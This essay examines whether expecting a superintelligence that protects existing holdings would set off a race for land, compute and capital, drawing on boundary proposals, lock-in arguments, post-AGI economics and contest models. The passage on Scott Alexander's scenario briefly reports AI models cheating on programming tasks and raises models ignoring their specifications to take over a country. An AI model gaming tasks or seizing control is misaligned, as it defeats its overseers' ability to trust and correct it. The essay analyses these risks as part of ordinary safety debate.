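# Would expecting a superintelligence that protects existing holdings intensify the race for resources?

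## Why the arrival of a boundary-preserving AI could act as a deadline

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything that takes thought. Nobody has built one, and researchers disagree about what the first should do. Some propose a boundary-preserving superintelligence, with the narrow job of protecting the boundaries of people, companies and states and leaving everything else to them. It would refrain from crossing those boundaries itself and, in some versions, also stop others from crossing them. "Boundaries" here include people's bodies, what they own and what states govern.

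Suppose a boundary-preserving AI protected whatever each party held on the day it arrived. From that moment, the freeze, nobody could take an actor's holdings without its consent. Holdings are the land, energy, compute (the chips and data centres that run AI), money, territory and other assets an actor controls. Anyone who saw the freeze coming would have a reason to acquire more beforehand, and so would their rivals. The worry is that a promise of peace would set off this kind of competition, called a resource race.

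### Boundaries as a floor for safety

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, developed much of the idea's current form in a series of posts that he began in July 2022. He defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of some physical or abstract space. His examples, listed in Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a computer network and a national border. Critch treats boundaries as more basic than preferences. In Lakin's illustration, an AI would respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, without having to work out what the bacterium wants.

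Lakin prefers the word "membrane", and in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* he suggests using Markov blankets to measure how badly one has been pierced. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens a system off from its surroundings, so someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Real skins and borders do this only roughly, so Lakin measures the piercing by how much information leaks inward across the blanket.

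David Dalrymple (davidad) has a plan for safe AI, the Open Agency Architecture, that needs a short list of harms an AI's plans must verifiably avoid. In January 2023, he named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite goal for this purpose. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written dialogue with Lakin, he agrees that he means the boundaries of moral patients (beings whose treatment matters for their own sake), chiefly humans, then to some degree animals and plants, and maybe nations and institutions.

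In a reply under Lakin's post on membranes, he set out a test for a violation that compares a detailed model of the world with a simplified one, in which a person is a unit with senses and actions. An act violates the person's boundary if it makes the simple model predict less accurately than it would have without the act. The test measures this accuracy against the best model that has the same variables but lets causes cross the boundary freely. Ordinary speech does not violate the boundary, because the simple model already includes hearing. Encasing an occupied house in concrete probably does, because in the simple model, people can walk out into the street.

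Neither Lakin nor davidad presents boundary preservation as all one would want from an AI. Lakin calls it "bare minimum safety" because a person whose membrane holds stays alive and in charge of whatever is inside it, but may still get nothing good from the world outside. Under davidad's test, withholding a cure from a dying stranger is not a violation. Destroying all of someone's food sources almost surely isn't one either, so he would add a few positive duties, such as supplying clean water and food. Full alignment, meaning an AI that serves human values in general, is far harder to achieve, and the hope is that builders could reach this minimum first and then work on the rest in safety.

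### From skin to property

The food example also shows that property is far from central to the idea of boundaries. By the same reasoning, a farmer who loses a field to a stronger neighbour has probably suffered no boundary violation. Lakin extends the idea to property in a single sentence, which suggests that it may be possible to formalise and enforce the boundaries of physical property rights as well. Critch's examples of a yard fence and a national border also support that extension, but he warns that he does not mean just any constraint or social norm, and much of what firms and rich people own consists of such constraints and norms. Unlike a fence, which stops a cow whatever anybody believes, a title deed to an overseas mine works only as long as courts and registrars honour it.

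A boundary-preserving AI would need to know where the boundaries are. A commenter on the dialogue between Lakin and davidad observed that property and sovereignty, unlike skin, can be bounded in several ways, and that the choice depends on local law and custom. The commenter suggested building systems that match the boundaries the law currently protects. This is probably the easiest instruction to write and the easiest for governments to accept. It could also freeze boundaries in place if "currently" comes to mean the day the system goes live.

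Bargaining theory, which is where Critch started, supports a similar conclusion. Two parties negotiate from their fallbacks, meaning what each would have if the talks failed. A fallback is secure only if something protects it, as a home protects a person who walks away from a bad offer. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Eric Neyman (2025) proposes a superintelligence whose job is to keep the peace, assuming its builders have learned to make AIs they can trust. It would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism and leave ordinary crime to governments. A commenter replied that if war is no longer the fallback, something else has to be, and that on Earth it might be present property rights without war. That would in effect freeze current holdings and make them the starting position in every later negotiation.

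Still, a freeze of all holdings goes further than the stated aims of these proposals. When davidad sketched his own night watchman in 2022, he graded it partly on whether any citizen fell below a baseline of access to natural resources, which might well require redistributing some resources. Neyman wants his watchman to avoid settling the long-run future, and would let a consensus of the major powers amend its duties. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, comes closer to a general protector of property. It describes an AI on every spacecraft bound for another star that enforces property rights, but also recommends careful reflection before anyone makes the rules final.

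### How long a freeze could last

If protection lapsed after a year or two, few people would rearrange their affairs to prepare for it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives a reason to think it could last far longer. Lock-in happens when an arrangement becomes so stable that it lasts indefinitely. The paper assumes only artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and argues that AGI would remove the usual reasons why institutions decay.

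One reason institutions drift is that they forget what their founders thought. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would make of a modern dilemma, because they did not write enough down, but an institution with AGI could store whole minds and consult them. It could also keep many copies, and the chance that random damage corrupts most of them falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Protecting a long computation against errors takes little extra computation, since simple redundancy increases a job of *w* steps to roughly *w* log *w*.

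Officials also have their own desires, and they eventually die. AI staff need not age. Their supervisors could test them in simulated crises, reset them to an earlier state, or put a hard question to a fresh copy that has not had time to drift. If the drift is random, a majority vote among many copies would cancel it.

Finnveden and his co-authors also consider enemies. They imagine a dominant institution that has no military or economic rival, at least for a time. It could spread what it needs across the planet, survive natural disasters, and watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a competitor. Invasions, contested successions, new technologies and coups have brought down past states, but they would pose little threat to a world government whose army was loyal software.

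*AGI and Lock-in* describes its arguments about memory and defence as solid and those about motivation as somewhat less certain. Its confidence is highest for institutions lasting millions of years on Earth, since an institution that accepted complete stagnation would have little to adapt to. For trillions of years, it rates success as more likely than not, leaving aside alien civilisations, and gives at least a 20% chance that this is feasible. These estimates concern what people could build if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to build it, and give little indication of whether they will. William MacAskill addresses that likelihood in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He is not confident that lasting lock-in events will occur, but he expects the variance in the future's value to shrink by about a third this century. His summary of that paper lists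 AGI-enforced institutions and the settlement of space among the possible causes.

A freeze on holdings that lasted two generations would give an ordinary investor nearly as much reason to race for resources as a permanent one. Someone who discounts the future at 5% a year gets about 77% of the value of a perpetual income from its first thirty years, and about 91% from the first fifty. The millions of years after that matter to actors who hardly discount at all, such as a state that thinks in centuries or a person who expects medicine to keep them alive. *AGI and Lock-in* also describes a gradual route, on which a dominant actor first secures a few decades of stability and extends them later. Those first decades would be enough to start a rush, although on that route it might be impossible to say exactly when the deadline fell.

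### Five conditions for a rush

For the prospect of a freeze to change what an actor does today, five things have to be true:

1. The actor expects a boundary-preserving superintelligence, as opposed to none, or one with different orders.
2. The actor can roughly foresee when it will arrive.
3. The actor believes it will protect holdings as they stand at that moment.
4. The actor believes those holdings will still matter afterwards.
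5. The actor can acquire more now at a bearable cost.

In an invented example, Ada and Bram graze cattle on a twenty-acre field that neither of them owns. The county announces that next spring it will permanently fence the field according to which land each of them is cultivating by then. A fenced acre earns its holder 10 a year, and breaking an acre over the winter with hired oxen costs 60. If the fences stood for only one year, neither would plough, because an acre would earn less than it cost to break. Permanent fences make each acre worth 200 at a 5% discount rate, so both plough all winter. If they are equally quick, each ends up with ten acres, and together they have spent 1,200 on a division they could have had by agreeing to split the field in half. If they bid against each other for the oxen, the cost per acre could climb towards 200, leaving neither of them richer. Economists call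 this rent dissipation, the loss of a prize's value through the effort spent competing for it.

Ada may stop ploughing if any one of the five conditions changes. She might doubt that the county has a surveyor, or think he is as likely to come in forty years as in one. The county might draw the fences from last summer's grazing records, so ploughing would gain her nothing. The river might be about to wash away the field, or there might be no oxen for hire.

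Ada does not need certainty, but she needs more confidence than one might think. Suppose that without the fence, cattle trample her crop and she gets nothing. She then needs a 30% chance of the full 200 to break even. If she gives each of the first four conditions a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance of all four is 24%. Her expected gain is 48, less than the 60 she needs, so she stays indoors. Buying real assets can take less confidence, because something like a power station earns money whether or not a superintelligence comes to guard it. Expecting a freeze only has to make up the difference on purchases that were already close to worthwhile.

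Two of the conditions are especially doubtful. The first is that present holdings will be protected. The boundaries will probably be negotiated, and Neyman himself allows that getting the great powers to sign might require exceptions to the rule against invasion, for instance over Taiwan. Resources that nobody holds at the freeze, such as most of the solar system, would need a separate rule. The second is that holdings will still matter after transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least about as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI might leave land and energy as the scarce things worth having, or it might destroy the institutions that ownership depends on. *On owning galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to expect that today's shares will buy galaxies.

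### The other race, and the ways of getting more

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable AI first. Its prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all the others. Neyman fears that a country about to lose that race might do something drastic, even start a nuclear war, to keep a rival from gaining such a lead. If the loser's holdings were safe, losing would do it less harm, and that is much of the appeal of an AI that protects them. In the resource race, by contrast, an actor only needs to hold a lot when the AI freezes holdings, no matter who builds it, so even a country with no AI laboratory could compete.

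Compute is useful both in the race to build AI and in the race to acquire resources. A company that buys a hundred thousand chips may want to train a better model, own scarce hardware when ownership becomes permanent, or serve its customers, and the purchase looks the same in each case. Purchases of farmland and mineral rights are easier to interpret, because these assets do little to help anyone train a model.

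How an actor gains resources also matters. Building a power station adds to the world's resources, even if the builder hurries and overpays. Buying one transfers it by agreement, while seizing one takes it without the owner's consent and may wreck it. A freeze rules out only seizure. davidad makes the point about bodies with the example of surgery, which a patient may consent to but a protector with no concept of consent would stop. A sale also rests on consent, so trade could continue after the freeze much as before.

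If investors can still buy land after the freeze, they have less reason to rush to buy it now, unless, for example, they expect owners to charge more once their title is secure. The deadline matters much more to anyone who plans to acquire things without buying them, by occupying open land or by force. A government that wants a neighbour's province, for instance, cannot count on being able to buy it later.

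## Arguments over whether today's holdings would still count

Ada ploughs only if she expects the county to protect her acres and expects them to be worth having afterwards. Most of the argument about those two expectations is over whether ordinary wealth, such as shares, land and data centres, will survive the arrival of AI that can do all human work. It doesn't consider a superintelligence that protects existing holdings. Some people expect today's owners to become richer and more secure than any in history, while others expect their deeds and share certificates to become worthless.

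### Why capital could matter more

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) uses "capital" to mean factories, data centres and software as well as the money that pays for them. He argues that a rich backer today can order a factory but may fail to hire the few people who would make it succeed, because talented people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise and often devoted to a mission of their own. Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane, for example, lost to the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop. AI that replaces labour would remove this difficulty, because once an AI system is the best engineer in the world, anyone with enough chips can run a copy of it.

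Everyone without capital would lose ground at the same time. Most people have bargaining power because somebody needs their work, and the usual ways of rising from nothing, such as founding a company or making a discovery, depend on working better than other people. Rudolf doubts that politics would reduce the inequality afterwards. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes every large past reduction in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemic. He therefore expects those who have significant capital when AI starts replacing labour to keep their advantage permanently. If he is right, the arrival of such AI would be a deadline for acquiring capital even if nobody ever built a protector of boundaries. Much anxious talk about getting rich before it is too late rests on this premise. But the book's list of causes also counts against him, since the arrival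 of superintelligence might well cause a war or a state collapse.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain the economics in more detail in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless redistribution or some disaster interrupts it. They think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

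In the past, capital and labour were complements: each was of little use without the other. A carpenter's third hammer adds less than the first two, because he has only two hands. So when the rich accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise, which limits how far the rich can pull ahead. In the essay's other example, a few people own every oasis in a desert. If they all dig new ones until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell but earn less from it in total than before.

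Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms raise their capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. Below 1, the two are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. In a standard formula, capital's share of income is

*aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)*, with *r = 1 − 1/σ*,

where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour and *a* a fixed weight. Set *K* and *L* to 1 and *a* to 0.3, so that owners begin with 30% of all income, and then multiply capital by ten. If σ is 0.5, the owners' share drops to 4%, and their total income falls by about four fifths even though they own ten times as much. If σ is 2, their share rises to 58%, and their income grows about fivefold.

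Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They expect robots and AI to change that. A robot that can do any job does not need a worker to operate it, so the millionth robot is still useful, and robot owners' share of income rises towards 100%. Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result in a formal model. Once computers can do all the work that growth depends on, output rises in proportion to compute and labour's share of income falls towards zero, although people may keep some jobs that growth does not depend on.

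If this is right, what people hold when the change comes matters a great deal. A family house would do little to help anyone build or run robots, but the price of the median American house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which could become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world. Countries face a similar problem. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines for workers who had too few of them, which stops working when machines no longer need workers. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it began with, unless it has natural resources that an automated economy needs. A finance minister who believed this would want to build or buy a lot of capital or resources beforehand.

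Even so, starting positions would not settle everything. Trammell and Patel expect the largest fortunes to eventually belong to those among the early rich who save the most. A fortune growing by 6% a year would take about 240 years to catch up with one that started ten times larger and grew by 5%. That is soon enough to matter to a dynasty, but probably not to anyone planning for retirement or an election.

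### Who would enforce the old titles

*Capital in the 22nd Century* explores what follows if one accepts Piketty's model of inequality in a world where capital drives growth, but this does not show that ownership will survive long enough for the model to apply. In *Dos Capital*, a critique of the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz lists its assumptions, which are that people remain the main owners of capital, that they invest sensibly while surrounded by minds far better than their own, and that everybody respects their claims forever, even claims to galaxies. He thinks the conclusion follows trivially from these assumptions, but he does not believe them. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a legal title to the future with a crayon note claiming ownership of the sea.

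Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, argues in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) that economic models usually assume secure property, although a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company. Such a right holds only while the state has a monopoly on force, can see who breaks the rules, and is willing to act against them. Communist and colonial governments have shown how quickly property rights can change. In a comment that Zvi summarises, Kulveit also argues that human owners would lose their means of defence one after another, as their share of capital, capacity for violence and ability to make threats shrank towards zero and they eventually lost control of the state.

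Rudolf's own argument supports the same conclusion. He thinks a state has less reason to care about its people once it no longer needs their work. That reasoning also applies to shareholders, because a state can need a data centre without needing its owner.

Guive Assadi is more hopeful. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), he says he regards property rights as a stable way for different parties to coordinate. He would let AIs own property too, so that they have a stake in the legal system. Zvi replies that the AIs would then end up with nearly all the capital because they would be better investors. They might then respect each other's property but take everyone else's, as stronger groups have often done to rich but powerless minorities.

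Many of these objections no longer hold if we assume a boundary-preserving superintelligence, because the AI would provide the enforcement they say is missing. They are then reasons to doubt that anyone will build such an AI, or that its builders will tell it to protect today's owners.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, has described a scenario, one possibility among many, in which property survives without any special plan to protect it. AI companies publish specifications, documents that set out how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. The models are meant to act like good remote workers, who help the customer, obey national law, and defer to a board that can change the rules. If superintelligence comes soon after AI that can do a remote worker's job, there will have been little time to replace these instructions. Governments would consult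 obedient AIs, receive excellent advice and carry on. Money would keep its value partly because the people in charge are rich, and partly because a revolution would be hard to organise while so much else was happening.

Critics doubt that AI would keep following the instructions. Companies wrote them for chatbots, and the instructions mostly cover which requests to refuse. A model that follows them in conversation might ignore them once it could take over a country, and some models have already cheated on programming tasks despite their training. Alexander answers that no known way of controlling AI works in every situation. He argues that if people survive, they will have found one that does, and he sees no reason why training a model to follow a specification should be less likely to succeed than the alternatives. His answer seems fair, but it leaves open how likely survival is.

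Even a perfectly obedient AI might do little to protect existing holdings. OpenAI's specification tells its models not to act as enforcers of the law. An AI that followed this rule would not steal a farm, but it would leave others to respond if a neighbouring army stole it. Holdings would be only about as safe as courts and armies made them. They would be frozen in place only if somebody ordered the AI to defend them against other people, and Alexander's route to survival does not include that order.

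Whoever instructs the AI may also prefer different owners. During a rapid change, shareholders would formally have votes, but a few executives, engineers and officials would control the AI's instructions. One critic notes that Stalin rose by appointing loyal people to key posts, and suspects that the head of an AI company could do the same. Alexander thinks this would be hard, because the plotter would need a team skilled enough to rewrite the AI safely and willing to keep quiet for months. He points out that OpenAI's earlier alignment teams criticised their chief executive, quit and founded competitors.

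A small group in control might still choose something like property rights for itself, since dividing up space is a convenient way for people with different values to leave each other alone. But nearly every present owner could still lose out. The group could take equal shares, whereas dividing things according to today's shareholdings would give large portions to outsiders who had no way of insisting on them. The effect on the resource race depends on whether present owners would keep their holdings, and the case for that is a good deal weaker than the case that some kind of property will exist.

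### Rome's senators and France's nobles

The late Roman Empire had something like a freeze. Over several centuries, great landowners from the senatorial class had outcompeted small farmers, many of whom became their debtors and tenants. Around the year 300, the emperor Diocletian made many occupations hereditary, and Constantine later bound many tenants to the land they worked. The landowners benefited from these rules, but they increasingly depended on soldiers from outside their class to enforce them. By the eighth century, warriors and bishops ruled most of what had been the western empire. Some senatorial families survived by joining them, but the senators no longer ruled as a class.

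For a modern owner, AI would take the place of the soldiers. The lesson is weaker than it looks, because the senators declined so slowly that an investor in Diocletian's day could sensibly have ignored it. *AGI and Lock-in* also describes loyal software that might be safer to rely on than soldiers, but it would serve whoever commands it, who may not be the legal owner.

When the dictator Sulla seized power in Rome in the first century BC, he published lists of enemies, had them killed and took their property. Owning a large estate was a reason to be listed. If the arrival of superintelligence resembles Sulla's rule more than Diocletian's, people who accumulate a fortune now would be putting themselves in danger.

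French revolutionaries took many nobles' property by force. A boundary-preserving AI would prevent such seizures, but it might not stop a few clever nobles from making the kingdom's laws and finances so complicated that the others lost their estates by due process. Shareholders today rely on records they could never check themselves. If AI makes it easy to forge documents, recordings and whole sets of accounts, they may find it hard to prove what they own, or to tell whether a company has paid them everything it owes. A much more intelligent trader could also talk them into selling for almost nothing. An AI that permits every transfer with the owner's consent would have to decide when a signature counts as consent.

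### How much anyone could want

Extra holdings might add little to their owners' lives even if every property title survives. Zvi asks what anyone would do with the Andromeda galaxy, and says he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing while other people owned galaxies. If the price of a house today will one day buy a planet, someone who lives in a cheap flat to save for a second planet gives up a real comfort for one he will hardly notice.

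How much this weakens the incentive to accumulate depends on how fast satisfaction levels off as wealth grows. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling adds the same amount. If so, doubling one's share would bring the same benefit even after AI had made everyone a thousand times richer. The objection holds only if satisfaction levels off faster than that. For example, if satisfaction is *1 − 1/w*, where *w* is wealth, going from 1 to 2 adds 0.5, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only 0.0005.

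Some wants probably never level off like that. Positional goods are things whose value depends on having what others cannot, such as the most beautiful beach in the world. Alexander, replying to Rudolf in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, expects land on Earth and authentic old art to soar in value if humanity spreads through space, because nobody can make more of either. Some people might want a planet's worth of computing power to enlarge their own minds. Others have aims that extend beyond their own lives, and someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people or temples can do about twice as much with two galaxies as with one.

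Altruists have a reason to spend early. If many future owners of galaxies share their aims, one more donor will add little, whereas money to help the arrival of AI go well has to be spent beforehand. States are harder to satisfy than individuals, because a state's security depends on how it compares with its rivals, and that comparison doesn't change if both sides gain a thousandfold. The argument from satisfied wants is therefore strongest for private savers, who are probably the least able to start a dangerous race for territory or energy.

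### When a small chance is enough

Ada needed a 30% chance of protection because her ploughing was worthless without it. Cleo, another invented investor, needs a much smaller chance because her investment would gain value either way. She has 100 in a fund that grows by 5% a year, and she is thinking of moving it into desert land that would gain 4% a year. After ten years, the fund would be worth 163 and the land 148, so betting on a freeze would cost her 15 if none came. If a freeze would make the land worth twenty times as much and leave the fund unchanged, she would break even with about a 0.5% chance of a freeze.

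Extinction doesn't affect her choice between the land and the fund, as long as she measures that chance among the futures in which people survive, because both would become worthless. It matters far more to someone deciding whether to save the money or spend it now.

*Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* suggests how low a sceptic's estimate might go. Kulveit imagines an analysis that makes ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, and finds that all ten hold in only 0.6% of possible worlds. He rightly treats this as a reason to distrust economic forecasts. But a 0.6% chance of a profitable freeze would still be just enough for Cleo to buy the land.

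She would be much more cautious if she expected to keep less of the gain or value it less. If a tax took nine tenths of the windfall, the chance she needs would rise to about 5%, and Alexander thinks it fairly likely that governments will impose taxes or something similar. If the 100 is everything she has, and her satisfaction follows the sharply flattening curve, she needs nearly 10% even without a tax. She should also consider unlikely outcomes that count against buying, such as a new ruler who confiscates large estates or a superintelligence that penalises last-minute buyers, which is about as speculative as one that rewards them.

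A government that hopes to seize a neighbour's province before the freeze would risk far more than Cleo. It would lose lives and money in the war whether or not the freeze ever came, so it would need far more confidence than she does in both the AI and its orders.

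## Models of accumulation before a known or expected cutoff

If people come to expect a freeze, and expect their holdings to count afterwards, they still have to decide how much to spend on preparing for it. Economists have long studied rivals who pay now for a share of something that later becomes fixed. In their models, the number of rivals affects the amount spent a good deal, and the harm depends on what the money is spent on.

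### A raffle for the field

The standard starting point is a contest that Gordon Tullock described in 1980, which works like a raffle. Each rival buys tickets, nobody gets a refund, and a rival's chance of winning equals its share of all the tickets sold. The math is the same if the rivals instead divide the prize in proportion to their spending, which is closer to how people acquire land.

Call the prize's value *V*, one rival's spending *x* and everyone's spending together *X*. The rival expects to gain *(x/X)V − x*. One more unit of spending raises its share by *(X − x)/X²*, so it keeps spending until *V(X − x)/X²* has dropped to 1. If *n* equal rivals all reason this way, *X* equals *nx*, and each of them spends

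*V(n − 1)/n²*.

Ada and Bram's field has twenty acres worth 200 each, or 4,000 in all. Suppose the county now divides it in proportion to what each of them spends on ploughing. By the formula, each spends 1,000. Ada stops there because spending another 1 would win her only a further four-thousandth of the field, which is worth 1. They each get ten acres, and together they have spent half of the field's value on ploughing. If ten farmers compete, each spends 360 to get two acres worth 400, and together they spend nine tenths of the field's value.

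*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) defines that fraction, total spending divided by the value of the prize, as the rent dissipation rate. In Tullock's contest, the rate doesn't depend on how valuable the prize is. Two rivals would together spend half the prize's value, whether it was a coal seam or a continent. This result assumes that effort has a constant price. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyzes a contest in which doubling one's effort quadruples its cost. There the rate rises with the value of the prize and can exceed 100%, although contestants who were free to stay out would presumably do so before it got that high. Rising costs are likely in a rush, when everybody wants the same scarce supplies.

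A race for resources would probably consist of many separate acquisitions over several years. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* proves that expected spending in a contest fought as a series of battles is always below the value of the prize. One reason is that a rival who has fallen far behind has less to gain from trying. But the proven upper limit on spending approaches 100% of the prize's value as the minimum number of battles needed to win increases, so the result offers little reassurance about a race with many rounds.

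People usually spend more than the formula predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 laboratory studies of the raffle with equal players, and 28 of them found significant overspending. The median was 72% above the prediction. In one experiment, pairs overspent by 30%, groups of four by 61% and groups of nine by 230%, so the nine together paid nearly three times what the prize was worth.

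Some of this overspending comes from confusion. Players who choose almost at random spend more when they are given more to spend. In groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where the formula predicts 22.5 each, players given 60 spent 29.3 on average and players given 40 spent 21.0. Some of it also comes from a wish to win. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40% of players still spent something to try to win. Governments are less likely than volunteers to misread the rules, but I would not count on them to care less about winning.

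Overconfidence can raise spending further when there are many rivals. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, suppose that each contestant overestimates how much its own effort counts. If ten farmers each overestimate by a quarter, their total spending on the field rises from 3,600 to about 4,280, more than the field is worth. With only Ada and Bram, the same mistake lowers the total slightly, because each thinks they are already ahead. Overconfidence also draws in more contestants. Two overconfident superpowers might therefore waste less than many overconfident firms.

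### Claiming land too early

In the raffle, everyone pays at the same time. Under a rule of first possession, where the first to occupy an unowned thing becomes its owner, rivals also choose when to claim it, and they tend to do so too soon.

In *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, Haddock imagines farmers in the East who could move to an empty plot in the West that is big enough for one farm. A farmer's labour and tools earn 200 a year in the East. In the West they would earn less at first, but the return grows by 10 every year and reaches 200 in year *t*, which is the best time to move. From then on, the plot's owner earns a growing surplus, worth 1,100 at a discount rate of 10%. Somebody will give up 10 by moving a year early to get that surplus, and somebody else will move the year before that. The plot ends up being claimed ten years too early. The losses up to year *t*, with interest,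 then also come to 1,100, which cancels the whole gain from the new farm.

Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, give a general version. A claimant with no rivals waits until a year's income from the land covers a year's interest on the cost of claiming it. Rivals claim the land as soon as the present value of all its future income covers that cost. If claiming costs 100, the interest rate is 5% and the income grows by 2% a year, the lone claimant waits until the land yields 5 a year. Rivals take it when it yields 3, about 25 years earlier.

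Expecting a superintelligence to protect existing holdings creates a deadline for claiming open land, but the deadline alone gives rivals no reason to move earlier, because they already claim land as soon as it pays to. It hurries only those who were waiting because nobody else was interested. However, much of the expense of a claim lies in defending it, and if an AI takes over the defense, a claimant has to hold the land only until the AI arrives. Land that would not be worth claiming if its owner had to guard it for a century might be worth claiming if ten years were enough.

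The rush would also depend on what the AI counted as holding something. Nineteenth-century whalers, for example, had two rules for deciding who owned a whale. Under one, it belonged to the ship whose harpoon was fastened to it. Under the other, used for the more aggressive sperm whale, it belonged to the ship that struck it first, as long as that ship kept up the chase. If the AI accepted a planted flag as a claim, a few actors could cheaply claim enormous areas. If it required actual use, such as ploughing the land, they would have to spend far more.

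Differences between rivals reduce the waste. The claimant with the lowest costs can move just before the runner-up would find it worthwhile, and so keep the value of its advantage. If everyone knows who that is, the others may not compete at all. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, argues that where a race is likely, the law tends to assign ownership when claimants differ most. The advantage can disappear if rivals copy the leader's methods. If only one country can mine the seabed, for example, others may soon be able to as well.

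Economists disagree about how much real races have wasted. Lueck and Miceli count Anderson and Hill, who wrote *The Race for Property Rights* (1990), among the critics who think that free land for American homesteaders caused wasteful races. They cite Douglas Allen for the view that the waste was minimal. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* finds no basis for such waste in claims to water. Early claimants knew equally little about which sites were best, and their search revealed information that later claimants could use.

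Haddock's preferred remedy is for the government to take title first and auction the land when it becomes useful. Bidders then pay the surplus to the treasury, and nobody gains by arriving early. He also considers titles that expire. If ownership of the western plot lapsed ten years after year *t*, the surplus would shrink from 1,100 to about 290, and the first claim would come five years too early instead of ten. Lueck and Miceli point out that auctions have costs too, because somebody has to survey the land, police it and run the sale. States have no government above them, which is a harder problem for a freeze. Haddock concedes in a footnote that if seizing title makes a sovereign richer, other sovereigns will compete to seize it.

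### A race to save

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a race among ordinary savers in which the cutoff is the arrival of transformative AI. The economy has many identical households. Each earns wages, owns some capital, and decides every year how much to consume and save. The households don't know when the AI will arrive, but they agree on the probability that it will arrive in each future year.

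When it does arrive, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI workers replace all the human ones. The total amount of labour stays the same. The wages continue, but they now go to whoever controls the AI workers, and households with more capital on that day control more of them. If the average household receives 1 unit of AI labour, a household with capital *k* receives

*(k/K)^λ ÷ the average of (k/K)^λ across all households*,

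where *K* is average capital. The exponent λ measures how strongly wealth counts. If λ is 0, every household gets one AI worker to replace its own lost wages, however rich it is. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. A household with twice the capital of all the others would get twice as much AI labour as they do if λ is 1, and sixteen times as much if λ is 4. Maresca thinks λ could well be above 1, because the richest actors may be best placed to take control of AI systems.

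An extra unit of capital therefore earns its owner two things. One is the usual return from production. The other is a better position on the day the AI arrives, which Maresca calls the strategic premium:

*p × (λ/k) × the sum over all later years i of βⁱ × wᵢ × u′(cᵢ)*.

Here *p* is the chance that the AI arrives next year, and *λ/k* is the extra AI labour that one more unit of capital would then bring. The sum is the value of what that labour would earn. Each term is the wage in a later year, *wᵢ*, multiplied by the satisfaction from a little more consumption that year, *u′(cᵢ)*, and discounted by a factor *β* of 0.99 for each year of waiting.

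Lending money earns no such premium, because only capital counts towards the share of AI labour. Lenders must therefore receive a higher interest rate to make up for the premium they forgo. Otherwise, everyone would want to borrow without limit to buy capital. As a result, interest rates rise above what capital earns in production, even as the extra saving pushes those earnings down.

Maresca took the probabilities of arrival from two sets of forecasts. One is by Ajeya Cotra, an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The other is from the forecasting site Metaculus and puts more weight on the next few years. The resulting first-year interest rates are as follows.

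| λ | One year, Cotra | One year, Metaculus | Thirty years, Cotra | Thirty years, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Most of the increase in the one-year rate occurs between λ = 0, where wealth doesn't count, and λ = 1. That change more than triples the rate, while going from 1 to 4 adds only one or two percentage points. These results don't establish whether actual interest rates have moved this way.

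Households initially save around 80% of output. The model's growth and depreciation rates imply that the same households would save about 29% if they did not expect transformative AI, so expecting it makes them cut consumption by roughly 70%. With λ at 0, they instead run down their capital for the first five to twelve years because they expect to be much richer later. Maresca calls the savings figures extreme and expects real households to respond less.

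Every household saves the same amount, so nobody's share changes and each still ends up with exactly one unit of AI labour. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. All the households would prefer an agreement to save less, but each would gain by breaking it.

### How far to trust the savings model

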